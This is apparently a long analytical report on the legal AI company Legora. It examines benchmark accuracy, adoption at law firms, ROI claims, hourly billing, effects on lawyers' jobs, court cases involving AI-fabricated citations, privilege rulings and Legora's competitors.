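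Accuracy also varied by subject. Across all 13 models, Drozdov and colleagues found that 44.2% of answers on health law were fully correct, but only 14.9% of those on family law. Models passed about 20% of questions that required combining several authorities or reconciling conflicting ones, compared with 30% of the rest. Contracts with amendments or unusual definitions can pose a similar problem, so lawyers using Legora would do better to read all such contracts than to rely only on a random sample.

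### Specialised software against general models

Legora says that the quality of a legal AI product "is about more than the underlying model". Junestrand also expects that models will stop setting serious companies apart. Strong evidence shows that the software around a model matters. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search and reading tools, the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.8 answered fully correctly fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every other model got worse too.

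But Vals AI's software has only five basic tools, and anyone can download it. To justify a high price, Legora's software has to be better than what a rival or a model company could offer, which is much harder to show.

ChatGPT's near tie with three legal products in 2025 counts against a large advantage for specialised software. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) found a much wider spread in a test of retrieval systems. The researchers asked yes/no questions about state laws and compared the answers with a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor:

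| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| STARA, a custom tool for researching statutes | 83% |
| Standard retrieval | 70% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |

So good specialised software beat a standard system by 13 points, but two of the best-known legal research products did worse than the standard system. The researchers also found that many of STARA's apparent errors were omissions by the government's attorneys, and raised its accuracy score to 92%. That figure is not comparable with the 58% for Westlaw AI, because a similar review might raise the other scores too.

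In a more direct comparison in April 2026, a lawyer, the specialised product Ivo and Anthropic's Claude for Word each reviewed the same 19 contracts. Three experienced lawyers scored the reviews without knowing who had produced them. Ivo did better than Claude, according to BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown*. This supports Legora's case, but 19 contracts is a small sample and it is unclear who paid for the study. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

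OpenAI now sells Astra for Law, which *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. In Artificial Analysis' test, the newer version, Astra for Law 6.2, got 20.8% of tasks fully right, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap is only seven tasks out of 120, so it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, specialisation helps, but companies other than legal AI start-ups can also provide it. Legora and Harvey can both build on Astra for Law.

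Harvey has trained a model on legal work, starting from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Harvey says the training raised the share of tasks the model gets fully right by nine percentage points on LAB and by two points on a separate set of contract tasks. Legora decided against this kind of training in 2023. The LAB results give that decision some support, because OpenAI's general model also gained nine points in Vals AI's test between September and November, and Legora can use the newer model without paying for any training.

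Legora's own figures suggest that both its software and the underlying models improve quality. Changes to the software around the model, or harness, raised quality by about 5% in two months, and the move to GPT-6 Astra added about 3%. But the 5% figure only compares Legora's software with an earlier version of itself. A customer deciding whether to pay for Legora needs to know how much better it is than ChatGPT or Claude with the same documents. Legora has the cases, checklists and model access to run that comparison, but has not published one.

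## How law firms use legal AI, and what happens to fees and jobs

Without a direct comparison between Legora and ordinary chatbots, the best evidence is whether lawyers who have Legora keep using it. Hanson calls Crowell & Moring's account the most detailed public record of what Legora has done inside a firm. The US firm tried the software with more than 40 attorneys in late 2025 and launched it firmwide in January 2026. By July, 91% of its more than 700 attorneys had become users, and the firm had recorded over two million interactions.

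The figure of two million interactions is hard to interpret because the firm doesn't define an interaction. Over 35 weeks, it averages about 90 a week for each of roughly 640 attorney users, and fewer once support staff are included. Ninety a week is 18 a working day, which a lawyer could reach in one or two conversations if every follow-up question counts.

Weekly use is a more informative measure. The firm reports that nearly 70% of "those attorneys" use Legora at least once a week. That is just under 490 people if the phrase means all its attorneys, or about 445 (64% of the total) if it means only the 91% who are users. Either way, most of the firm's lawyers use Legora every week, which is a good result for software in its first year.

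Crowell & Moring is probably not a typical customer, though. The pilot attorneys were already heavy users of the firm's own AI platform, and the firm requires AI training. Firms are also less likely to issue press releases about disappointing numbers. Crowell & Moring still uses its own platform and dozens of other AI tools alongside Legora.

Junestrand offers a more striking figure. Legora's daily active users, he writes, spend more than two hours a day on it. The average covers only people who used the software that day. Take a hypothetical firm of 100 lawyers:

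- 20 use Legora every working day, for two and a half hours.
- 50 use it one day a week, for an hour.
- 30 never use it.

On an average day, the 20 regulars and 10 of the occasional users log in. Those 30 people spend 60 hours on Legora, or two hours each. The firm could truthfully report that 70% of its lawyers use Legora every week, but the average across all 100 lawyers is 36 minutes a day. If the occasional users stopped using Legora, the time per daily active user would rise to two and a half hours, even though total use had fallen.

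Estimates of the time legal AI saves depend on which users are counted. In a survey of Harvey's customers by the research firm RSGI, power users at law firms saved 11 hours a week and everyone else saved four, according to Harvey. If a fifth of lawyers were power users, the average would be 5.4 hours, about half the figure a salesperson could quote by citing only power users. Training the others might not close the gap, because some power users may have work that better suits the software.

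Some firms buy licences only for the groups most likely to use them. In Sacra's *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, an anonymous innovation director says the cost of a firmwide rollout outweighs the benefit, and expects vendors to sell to particular practice groups instead. This is one person's view, and Crowell & Moring evidently disagrees. But if many large firms buy this way, vendors earn much less from their famous customers than those firms' total number of lawyers suggests.

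### What the 80% and 15% figures measure

Hanson argues that the most important fact about the market is that lawyers use AI for much less legal work than it can do. According to the profile, AI models available in early 2026 could handle roughly 80% of legal tasks, but only 15% of lawyers used AI in their daily work. That would leave Legora plenty of room to grow.

The figures appear to come from Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a study published by Anthropic, but neither measures what Hanson says it does. The study gives its numbers for law only in a chart, so both percentages are approximate.

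**The 80% is a score for how much AI could speed up the work.** It uses ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2023). A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory average these scores within each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes, and then across occupations, weighted by the number of people employed. If lawyers spent 70% of their time on tasks that score 1, 20% on tasks that score 0.5 and 10% on tasks that score 0, the result would be 80%, although AI could speed up tasks that take 90% of their time. A task that AI makes twice as fast may also still need a lawyer. The ratings reflect the models of early 2023, so they are a poor guide to what models could do in 2026.

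**The 15% score reflects which legal tasks people already use Claude for.** A task counts as covered if a model could speed it up and Anthropic sees enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use gets full weight, and use that only assists a person gets half. For example, legal work would score 15% if people used Claude only as an assistant, for tasks that take up 30% of working time. The score could therefore be low even if every lawyer used AI, and lawyers who use only OpenAI's models add nothing to it. It could also overstate adoption, because a task counts once total use passes a threshold, even if most lawyers still do it by hand.

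Fortune (2026) described the second measure as "actual AI adoption", which a reader could easily take to mean the share of people who have adopted AI.

Legora can close only part of the gap between the two scores, so subtracting 15 from 80 doesn't give the size of its market. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking among the possible reasons for the gap. Legora can help with the software but can do less about checking, because a lawyer remains responsible for the work.

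### The $6.4 million estimate

Most surveys on what legal AI is worth to a firm come from companies that sell it or sell training in it. Legora worked with the industry analyst Ari Kaplan on telephone interviews with 31 law firms that use its software. In Legora's ROI report, 58% of the firms say the software reduced non-billable hours, or time spent on work that no client pays for, and 42% say it helped them win new work. All the interviewees were responsible for technology at their firms, so many were judging a purchase they had helped to make.

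Legora has also studied its in-house customers, all at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. CFOtech Australia reports that 77% saw faster turnaround and that 87% said losing AI would disrupt their daily work. All the percentages it reports are consistent with a sample of 30 people. If that was the sample size, one person's answer would move a result by about three points.

LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026) covers research by BARBRI, a legal training company, which found that firms are adopting AI faster than they can track its effect on lawyers' behaviour. The finding suits BARBRI's business, but it also gives a reason to doubt the other surveys, because a technology manager who can't measure what lawyers do differently can only guess how many hours they save.

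Legora turns those guesses into dollars. Its listing on Microsoft Marketplace promises more than four non-billable hours saved per user each week and $6.4 million in additional billing a year per 100 lawyers, or $64,000 per lawyer. The number varies from place to place:

| Source | Hours saved per week | Extra billing per 100 lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Legora's ROI report | 3.3 | $5.4M |
| Microsoft Marketplace | 4+ | $6.4M |
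| Legal Support Network, on a Legora study | 4.3 | $6.9M |

All three results are close to the result of a simple formula: hours saved per week × 46 working weeks × $350 an hour × 100 lawyers. For four hours, this comes to $6.44 million. The formula assumes that every lawyer saves the average amount, that the firm fills all the saved time with paying work, and that clients pay the full rate for it.

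The first assumption fails at Crowell & Moring, where about two thirds of the attorneys use Legora each week. That lowers the $6.4 million to about $4.3 million. If the firm billed half of the saved hours, it would earn $2.1 million. Even that may be too high, because Legal Support Network reports that 52% of firms spend some of the freed time on contact with clients, which may be good for business but often isn't billable.

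Four hours a week is 184 hours a year. A lawyer who bills 1,700 hours a year would bill 11% more by billing those hours too. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) reports that billable hours per lawyer were 0.4% lower than a year earlier. The index covers many firms that don't use Legora, so a few Legora customers could have made large gains. But if lawyers were commonly using legal AI to bill 184 extra hours a year, the average would probably have risen.

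Legora can be a good purchase even if the estimate is far too high. If a licence costs about $3,000 a year, as a competitor's price comparison suggests, a lawyer who bills $350 an hour covers the cost with nine extra billed hours, about 5% of the promised 184. That helps explain why firms sign up without measuring the savings carefully. It is weaker evidence that they will pay several times as much, which the October valuation seems to require. A firm whose lawyers are short of work gains nothing from freeing more of their time.

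### Why hourly billing can punish speed

The sales estimate concerns non-billable hours because a firm that bills by the hour loses money when AI speeds up the work its clients pay for. Hanson reports that about 90% of legal revenue still comes from hourly billing.

Suppose lawyers need two hours to review each of the 500 contracts from the earlier example. At $350 an hour, the client pays $350,000 for 1,000 hours. If Legora cuts the job to 300 hours, the bill falls to $105,000. The firm loses $245,000 in fees, and its lawyers have 700 free hours. If they fill those hours with other paying work, the firm earns as much as before and can serve more clients. Otherwise, its income falls and it also has to pay for the software.

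The firm would have to raise its rate to $1,167 an hour to earn the original $350,000. Thomson Reuters found that worked rates, the hourly prices that clients agree to, rose 7.0% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That is a large increase, but it offsets only a 6.5% fall in hours.

A fixed fee solves the problem more neatly. If the firm charges $200,000 for the whole review, the client saves 43% and the firm earns $667 per hour worked. But the firm may not keep that profit for long. Hanson points out that clients see little difference between law firms in most practice areas, so firms that use AI to work faster and more cheaply force their competitors to follow. Once a rival offers the same review for $150,000, much of the gain goes to the client.

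Hanson writes that firms feel pressure to charge for results instead of hours and that some have embraced the change, but 90% of revenue is still billed by the hour. In Legora's ROI report, 29% of the firms, which would be nine of the 31, said the software had made fixed or capped fees easier to offer.

Legora tells law firms that they can keep their billable hours and recover the time they now waste, but its valuation makes most sense if software takes over billable work. The pitch and the valuation can be compatible for a while, because firms can start by using the software for unpaid work. However, unpaid time is limited. The large sums are in billable hours, which Legora's law firm customers have the most reason to protect.

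In-house departments have no such conflict, because they save money whenever they finish a job without an outside firm. This may partly explain why they now account for more than 40% of Legora's new business.

### What clients are doing about fees

In January, Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* found that many companies' chief lawyers planned to cut spending significantly. In the third quarter of 2025, Thomson Reuters had already found large corporate clients moving work to firms with lower rates. Legal.io's *2026 State of the U.S. Legal Market* describes a similar shift to cheaper firms and alternative providers, and LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that the telecoms company AT&T is cutting the number of law firms it uses.

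These moves can all be explained without AI. Companies were cutting their lists of law firms long before ChatGPT, often to get better prices from the firms they kept, and a client facing steep rate increases has reason to look for a cheaper firm. A fall in outside legal spending at companies that adopted AI, compared with similar companies that did not, would be clear evidence that AI was moving work in-house.

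Law firms' rates are rising faster, which suggests that AI has not given clients much more power to negotiate discounts. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the industry's strong start to the year partly to record gains in billing rates. Locally based firms in Texas raised rates by 10.3%, up from an earlier increase of 7.3%, according to Texas Lawbook (2026). Clients may be getting more for each hour, since lawyers can do more work in an hour with AI, but they are not paying less for it.

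### Whether there will be enough work for lawyers

Junestrand expects lawyers to stay busy because, according to the letter, the legal industry "has always had more work than lawyers to do it" and AI has not changed that.

The contract review shows how this could work. Suppose that, before AI, the buyer thought $350,000 was too much to review all 500 contracts and paid lawyers to read only the 50 largest. At two hours each, that took 100 hours and cost $35,000. With AI, each contract takes 36 minutes, so the buyer asks for all 500. The lawyers now work 300 hours and charge $105,000, three times as much as before, even though each contract takes 70% less time.

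This outcome depends on how much extra work clients order. Total hours equal the number of tasks times the hours per task. If AI cuts the hours per task by a share *s*, the number of tasks has to grow by *s* / (1 − *s*) just to keep total hours the same:

| Fall in hours per task | Growth in tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 14% |
| 37% | 59% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 233% |
| 90% | 900% |

The first two rows use the smallest and largest time savings in the 2025 trial with law students. Growth of 14% over a few years is easy to imagine, but 900% is not, at least for the large companies that Legora's customers mostly serve.

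Economists call the optimistic case the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI's second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* suggests that the same may be happening among Harvey's customers. The paradox normally requires prices to fall. In the example, the buyer ordered ten times as many reviews because each one became 70% cheaper. If firms raise their rates as fast as they save time, the price of a review stays the same and clients have little reason to order more.

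Demand can also run out. Once the buyer's lawyers already review all 500 contracts, they have no more to add, so faster software, perhaps cutting the time per contract from 36 minutes to 10, would only reduce their hours. People and small businesses that can't afford a lawyer have many more unmet legal needs, but the firms that buy Legora rarely serve them.

The opposing case is strongest when an agent can do a whole task and needs a lawyer only to approve it, because the agent would then do most of the extra work that new demand creates. Hanson describes Legora's opportunity in these terms, estimating that a large firm frees about $250,000 a year for each senior associate who loses a job to the software. If Legora can charge for even a fraction of that, its revenue per customer could grow greatly.

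By Junestrand's figures, doubling software's share of the trillion-dollar legal industry from 4% to 8% would add $40 billion in software spending. If each of those dollars replaced a dollar of other spending, the remaining $960 billion would fall by about 4%, which a year or two of ordinary growth could make up. But customers buy software because it is cheaper than what it replaces. If each dollar replaced five dollars of lawyers' time, lawyers would lose $200 billion of work, about a fifth of the industry's total. Legora and Harvey need only part of the $40 billion, so both could meet their investors' expectations without a collapse in legal employment.

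### What the hours and profits show

Junestrand's condition can be checked against law firms' records, because the industry measures "demand" in billable hours, which reflect both the number of tasks and the time each one takes. If AI were saving more hours than clients were adding, demand would fall.

Demand for law firms' work has risen so far. Hanson reports that billable hours grew 2.5% in 2025, while the number of US lawyers grew 1.4%. Thomson Reuters found 2.7% growth in the first quarter of 2026, and its *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) showed demand on course for its best year since 2021.

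Profits have grown even faster, with the average US firm's profit up 13% in 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Thomson Reuters' State of the US Legal Market report* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, hours rose 2.7% and rates rose 7.0%, which together would raise fees by about 10%, with more than two thirds of the increase coming from rates. Hours per lawyer fell slightly, so AI has not obviously driven the boom. Thomson Reuters attributes much of the demand to geopolitical instability, which gives companies more rules and disputes to deal with.

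Law firm revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of 2026, so forecasts of a weaker year were wrong, at least about the timing. Thomson Reuters had warned in January that demand could contract by mid-year, and Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but 'warning signs' loom* suggested that slowing merger work could make 2026 leaner. Chief lawyers' stated plans to cut spending were a poor guide to what companies spent, so similar predictions about AI deserve some caution.

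British firms' results are less even. Rose (2026), in *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*, reports a PwC survey in which the top 100 firms were still growing but the ten largest were increasing their lead. In the US, too, productivity was falling at midsize firms in the second quarter of 2026 while it improved at the 200 largest. Large firms can spend more on AI, but they also have richer clients and can raise their rates more easily, so the gap alone is weak evidence that AI is helping them.

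Law firms are spending more on the tools. Thomson Reuters found that firms' costs for technology and knowledge management grew 11.6% in the second quarter, much faster than demand. The increase helps Legora, but its annual recurring revenue doubled in under six months, so most of its growth must have come from a larger share of firms' budgets.

These figures run through June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. They are good evidence that the AI of 2025 and early 2026 did not reduce US law firms' total hours, but much weaker evidence about the effect of agents that can finish whole tasks.

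### Junior hiring and layoffs

If AI replaces legal work, junior lawyers are likely to be affected first, because they have traditionally read the contracts and searched for cases. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) describes such a shift and gives the example of Cooley, a large US firm recruiting for 14 technology positions. Fourteen positions are far too few to show that engineers are replacing junior lawyers across the industry.

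But associates, the lawyers below partner level, worked more hours in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while equity partners, who own the firms, worked fewer. In the last quarter of 2025, associates' hours reached a record 1.55 times those of equity partners. Thomson Reuters found that layoffs drove the previous peak, during the 2008 financial crisis, but not this one. Firms have also been adding lawyers. Their technology and knowledge spending grew 11.6% in total but 8.7% per lawyer, which implies about 2.7% more lawyers. Texas Lawbook reports similar growth of 2.6% for the Texas firms.

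But these figures combine new graduates with associates in their eighth year. Total associate hours could still rise if a firm hired fewer graduates and gave its experienced associates more work. The figures also don't show what would have happened without AI, since firms might have hired even more people in such a strong market.

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for effects of AI on young workers across the US economy and found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. However, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in those occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop for older workers. It is a warning sign for graduates in general, but it may have little to do with law, because programmers and customer service staff are among the most exposed workers in the study.

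The law firm layoffs that have recently made news have mostly been of support staff. In July, K&L Gates announced that it would cut about 10% of its business services staff, following cuts at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). The firm's managing partner said the cut followed a review of its structure, intended to match how the business works now and support its growth. The statement Winter quotes does not mention AI.

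An employer's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of whether AI caused them. A firm may blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern, or leave AI out to avoid alarming its remaining staff. The job losses are real, but attributing them to AI would require comparing firms that adopted it early with similar firms that did not.

Some firms are still investing in junior lawyers. Ropes & Gray allows them 400 hours to learn AI, more than twice the time Legora says its software saves a lawyer in a year. A firm that expected to need few junior lawyers would have little reason to give them so much time for training.

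Hiring figures will also be slow to show the effects of AI. Large US firms typically recruit law students about two years before they start work, so many who joined in autumn 2026 received their offers in 2024, before Legora had sold its first $100 million of software or agents could handle a data room. The first graduates chosen by firms that had seen the agents of late 2026 will start in about 2028.

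## Court records of AI errors

When legal AI makes a mistake, someone at the law firm usually corrects it or nobody notices. Fabricated citations are an exception, because when a lawyer cites a case that a language model made up, the judge may describe the error in a public decision. These decisions concern legal AI in general, and many involve ordinary chatbots.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions on AI errors since April 2025. It held 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the court did not confirm that AI was involved.

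Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the records on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The database does not record firm size, so it cannot show whether large firms, Legora's most valuable customers, make fewer of these errors than small ones.

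The American total is high partly because US court records are easy to search. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### Why the count cannot give an error rate

The number of entries depends on three quantities that nobody knows:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share containing invented material × share of those that a court notices and discusses

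Suppose lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings and the database recorded 500 cases. That count would result if 0.1% of the filings contained invented material and courts caught half of them, or if 5% did and courts caught one in a hundred. The error rate is 50 times higher in the second scenario.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may be tired of writing about the problem.

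Part of the fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries came from earlier quarters (assuming no deletions). Still, AI use has been rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers generally followed that pattern, even a flat count would suggest fewer detected errors per AI-assisted filing.

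Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported on the database when it held about 712 decisions. In that article, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, by contrast, calls the errors a nuisance widespread enough to be treated as a core problem for the courts. Both could be right, because even if errors appear in a tiny share of filings, they can waste a lot of time when a judge has to search for a case that never existed.

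Much of Legora's work never reaches a court. If the software missed the definition of "assign" in contract 37, the mistake would become public only if the buyer discovered it and sued. The database is therefore almost no help in judging tabular review.

### How errors got past lawyers

One of the best-documented cases involving a large firm is *Lacey v. State Farm*, from California in May 2025. A lawyer at Ellis George used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief, then sent it to K&L Gates, a large international firm on the same side. The lawyers there put the research into the brief without knowing that AI had helped produce it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

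Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, found the brief persuasive until he tried to look up the cases it cited. He asked the lawyers about two of them, and they filed a new version that still contained several errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100 and refused the request that the brief supported. The error was easier to miss because two firms worked on the case and neither checked what the other had contributed.

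Also in May 2025, Latham & Watkins admitted an error in its defence of Anthropic against a group of music publishers. A lawyer had used Claude to format a reference to an academic article in an expert's statement, and Claude supplied the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed the mistake, perhaps because the link was correct and led to a real article. The judge struck out part of the expert's evidence.

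AI tools made for lawyers still carry a risk of errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, one such tool, and the appeals court warned that the danger remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

Training and a written policy do not always prevent AI errors in court filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed invented quotations attributed to real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not punish the firm.

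Some lawyers who cite false cases may not have meant to use AI. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during a web search (guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Buying the safest legal AI available might not prevent this kind of error.

Legora is not among the products Vaquill names in its account of the database. Its absence is weak evidence that it is reliable, because only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name any tool. Legora also added its main collection of US case law only in 2026, so American lawyers have had little time to cite cases from it.

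### Who pays for a mistake

The lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for it, whichever tool produced it. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An argument that relies on a nonexistent case does not meet that standard.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI. It says managers must set clear policies on the use of AI and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Legora could reasonably argue that a more reliable product needs less checking, but the opinion does not say how much less.

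Most penalties are small for a large firm. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. These amounts can include the other side's legal fees. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court called it a cover-up when the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported.

Other consequences can be worse than the fine. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, an appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they filed a correction. Clients can also lose their chosen lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute.

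A missed clause in a contract review could cost far more than any of these fines. Suppose the buyer in the 500-contract example overpays by $5 million because its law firm relied on a wrong answer. The buyer could sue the firm for negligence, and the firm might try to recover the money from Legora. But business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate output and limit the supplier's liability, often to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a firm paying Legora's average of $83,000 a year could recover at most $83,000, and the firm and its insurer would bear the rest.

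The liability limits in Legora's contracts are unclear. If they follow the usual pattern, Legora can sell software for use on very valuable deals without taking on much of the risk. But this also limits the share of a law firm's fees it can hope to capture, because clients pay lawyers partly to be responsible when something goes wrong.

### Whether AI conversations stay confidential

A client can normally refuse to show an opponent confidential messages with a lawyer about legal advice. American lawyers call this attorney-client privilege. A separate rule, work-product protection, covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

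i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. The best-known ruling of this kind is *United States v. Heppner*, from February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare documents about his defence and then sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Work-product protection failed because his lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents.

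A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, ruling that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material because it was preparation for her lawsuit. Privilege can end when a client shares a secret with almost any outsider, but work-product protection usually survives unless the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. Typing something into a chatbot is therefore more likely to end privilege than work-product protection.

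Most of the reasoning in *Heppner* would not apply to a law firm using Legora for a client. The user would be a lawyer, and the firm would normally have a contract requiring Legora to keep the material confidential. Law firms already store client files with outside technology companies on similar terms. But neither ruling involved a product like Legora, and a client who used one without involving a lawyer would have a weaker claim.

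These rulings give companies a good reason to keep employees from discussing legal problems on personal chatbot accounts. This helps Legora, but also OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell business versions of their chatbots with stricter confidentiality terms.

### What Legora's citator could catch

Legora announced its plan for a citator on 14 September 2026. Artificial Lawyer reports that the company also promised "a full ontology of law", presumably a structured map of how legal concepts, statutes and decisions relate to each other.

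A citator first checks whether a citation refers to a real case. It then finds later decisions that mention the case and labels each one as following, limiting or overruling it. Labeling is difficult because a court can reject one part of an earlier decision and approve another, or undermine it without saying so clearly. The attorney-editors Legora is hiring could check the labels that software assigns.

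Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask whether a merger counts as "assigning" a contract under a particular state's law. The answer could go wrong in several ways, which resemble the categories Hicks uses:

| Error in the answer | Can a citator catch it? |
|---|---|
| The model invents a case | Yes, if the collection of cases is complete enough |
| The case is real, but a later court overruled it | Yes, if the citator labels the later decision correctly |
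| The case is real and still valid, but concerns a different kind of merger | No, someone has to read it |
| The answer leaves out the client's best argument | No, a lawyer has to notice |

A citator may make the third error more dangerous. If the software marks a case as real and still valid, a hurried lawyer may assume it has verified the whole sentence. The lawyer in Brinsa's account cited real cases, so a citator would not have stopped him from misdescribing them. Hicks also cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to.

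Gaps in the collection can cause false alarms. Legora says it updates its US case law every 24 hours and checks each case by hand. When it announced the collection, before late August, coverage of state appeals courts began in 1950 for almost every state, and the company was still adding older decisions. A real case from 1930 might therefore have been missing, and the software would have to label it "not found" rather than "fake".

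LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have sold citators for decades, and Filevine launched its own 12 days before Legora's announcement. Filevine's chief executive says it performs at least as well as the two leading products (Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*). Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, already offers a free tool that checks whether a case exists and is building a free citator. A good citator could persuade some firms to drop an expensive research subscription, but the feature alone would do little to distinguish Legora from its competitors.

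### Fear of errors and demand for legal AI

Embarrassing court decisions have not stopped law firms from buying AI. Legora's ARR doubled between April and October 2026, while the database added hundreds of cases a quarter. Some cautious firms may have delayed purchases or bought fewer licences, but the sales figures don't measure any growth Legora lost as a result.

Fear of errors could help Legora if lawyers think specialised products are safer. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. Vaquill counted 117 entries that involve American lawyers and name a tool. About 57 of them mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, while roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

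These numbers do not show that specialised products are safer. Hicks notes that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI at work, so chatbots would produce more of the recorded errors even if both kinds of tool were equally reliable. Judges may also name ChatGPT more often because lawyers are more willing to admit using a well-known product.

Legora's stronger selling point is that it can show the source next to the answer, which makes checking quicker. A firm worried about sanctions might pay for that even if the model makes just as many mistakes. But if Charlotin is right that better models are making invented cases rarer, general chatbots will also invent fewer cases, and fear of fake citations will become a weaker reason to pay extra for Legora.

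## Rivals, suppliers and profit margins

Legora competes with companies that control resources it does not, such as case law databases, Microsoft Word and the underlying AI models. Several of these companies are also its suppliers or partners. The table lists its main rivals.

| Rival | What it controls | Legal product | Recent launch or extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Close ties to many large firms | Harvey | Added Intake for in-house departments, 14 October 2026 |
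| Thomson Reuters | The Westlaw case law database | CoCounsel | Linked to Anthropic's Claude, May 2026 |
| LexisNexis | The Lexis case law database | Protégé | Available in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Word, Outlook and Teams | Copilot for Legal | Launched 15 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | The Claude models | Claude for Legal | Launched 12 May 2026 |
| Google | The Gemini models | Gemini Enterprise for Legal | Preview announced 25 August 2026 |
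| OpenAI | The GPT models | Astra for Law | Launched 17 September 2026 |

### What each rival can do with its position

Harvey got into large firms early. Its founders had access to OpenAI's GPT-4 six months before ChatGPT came out, and the law firm Allen & Overy gave the software to 3,500 lawyers (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, *Harvey's strategic evolution*). Harvey can now build products with such firms, and is working with Latham & Watkins on software for setting up investment funds, which the two might later sell to other firms (Lewallen, 2026, *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools*). Legora could make a similar deal with another firm, but Latham's rival Kirkland & Ellis chose the data company Palantir for its own funds project, so large firms don't have to use a legal AI company.

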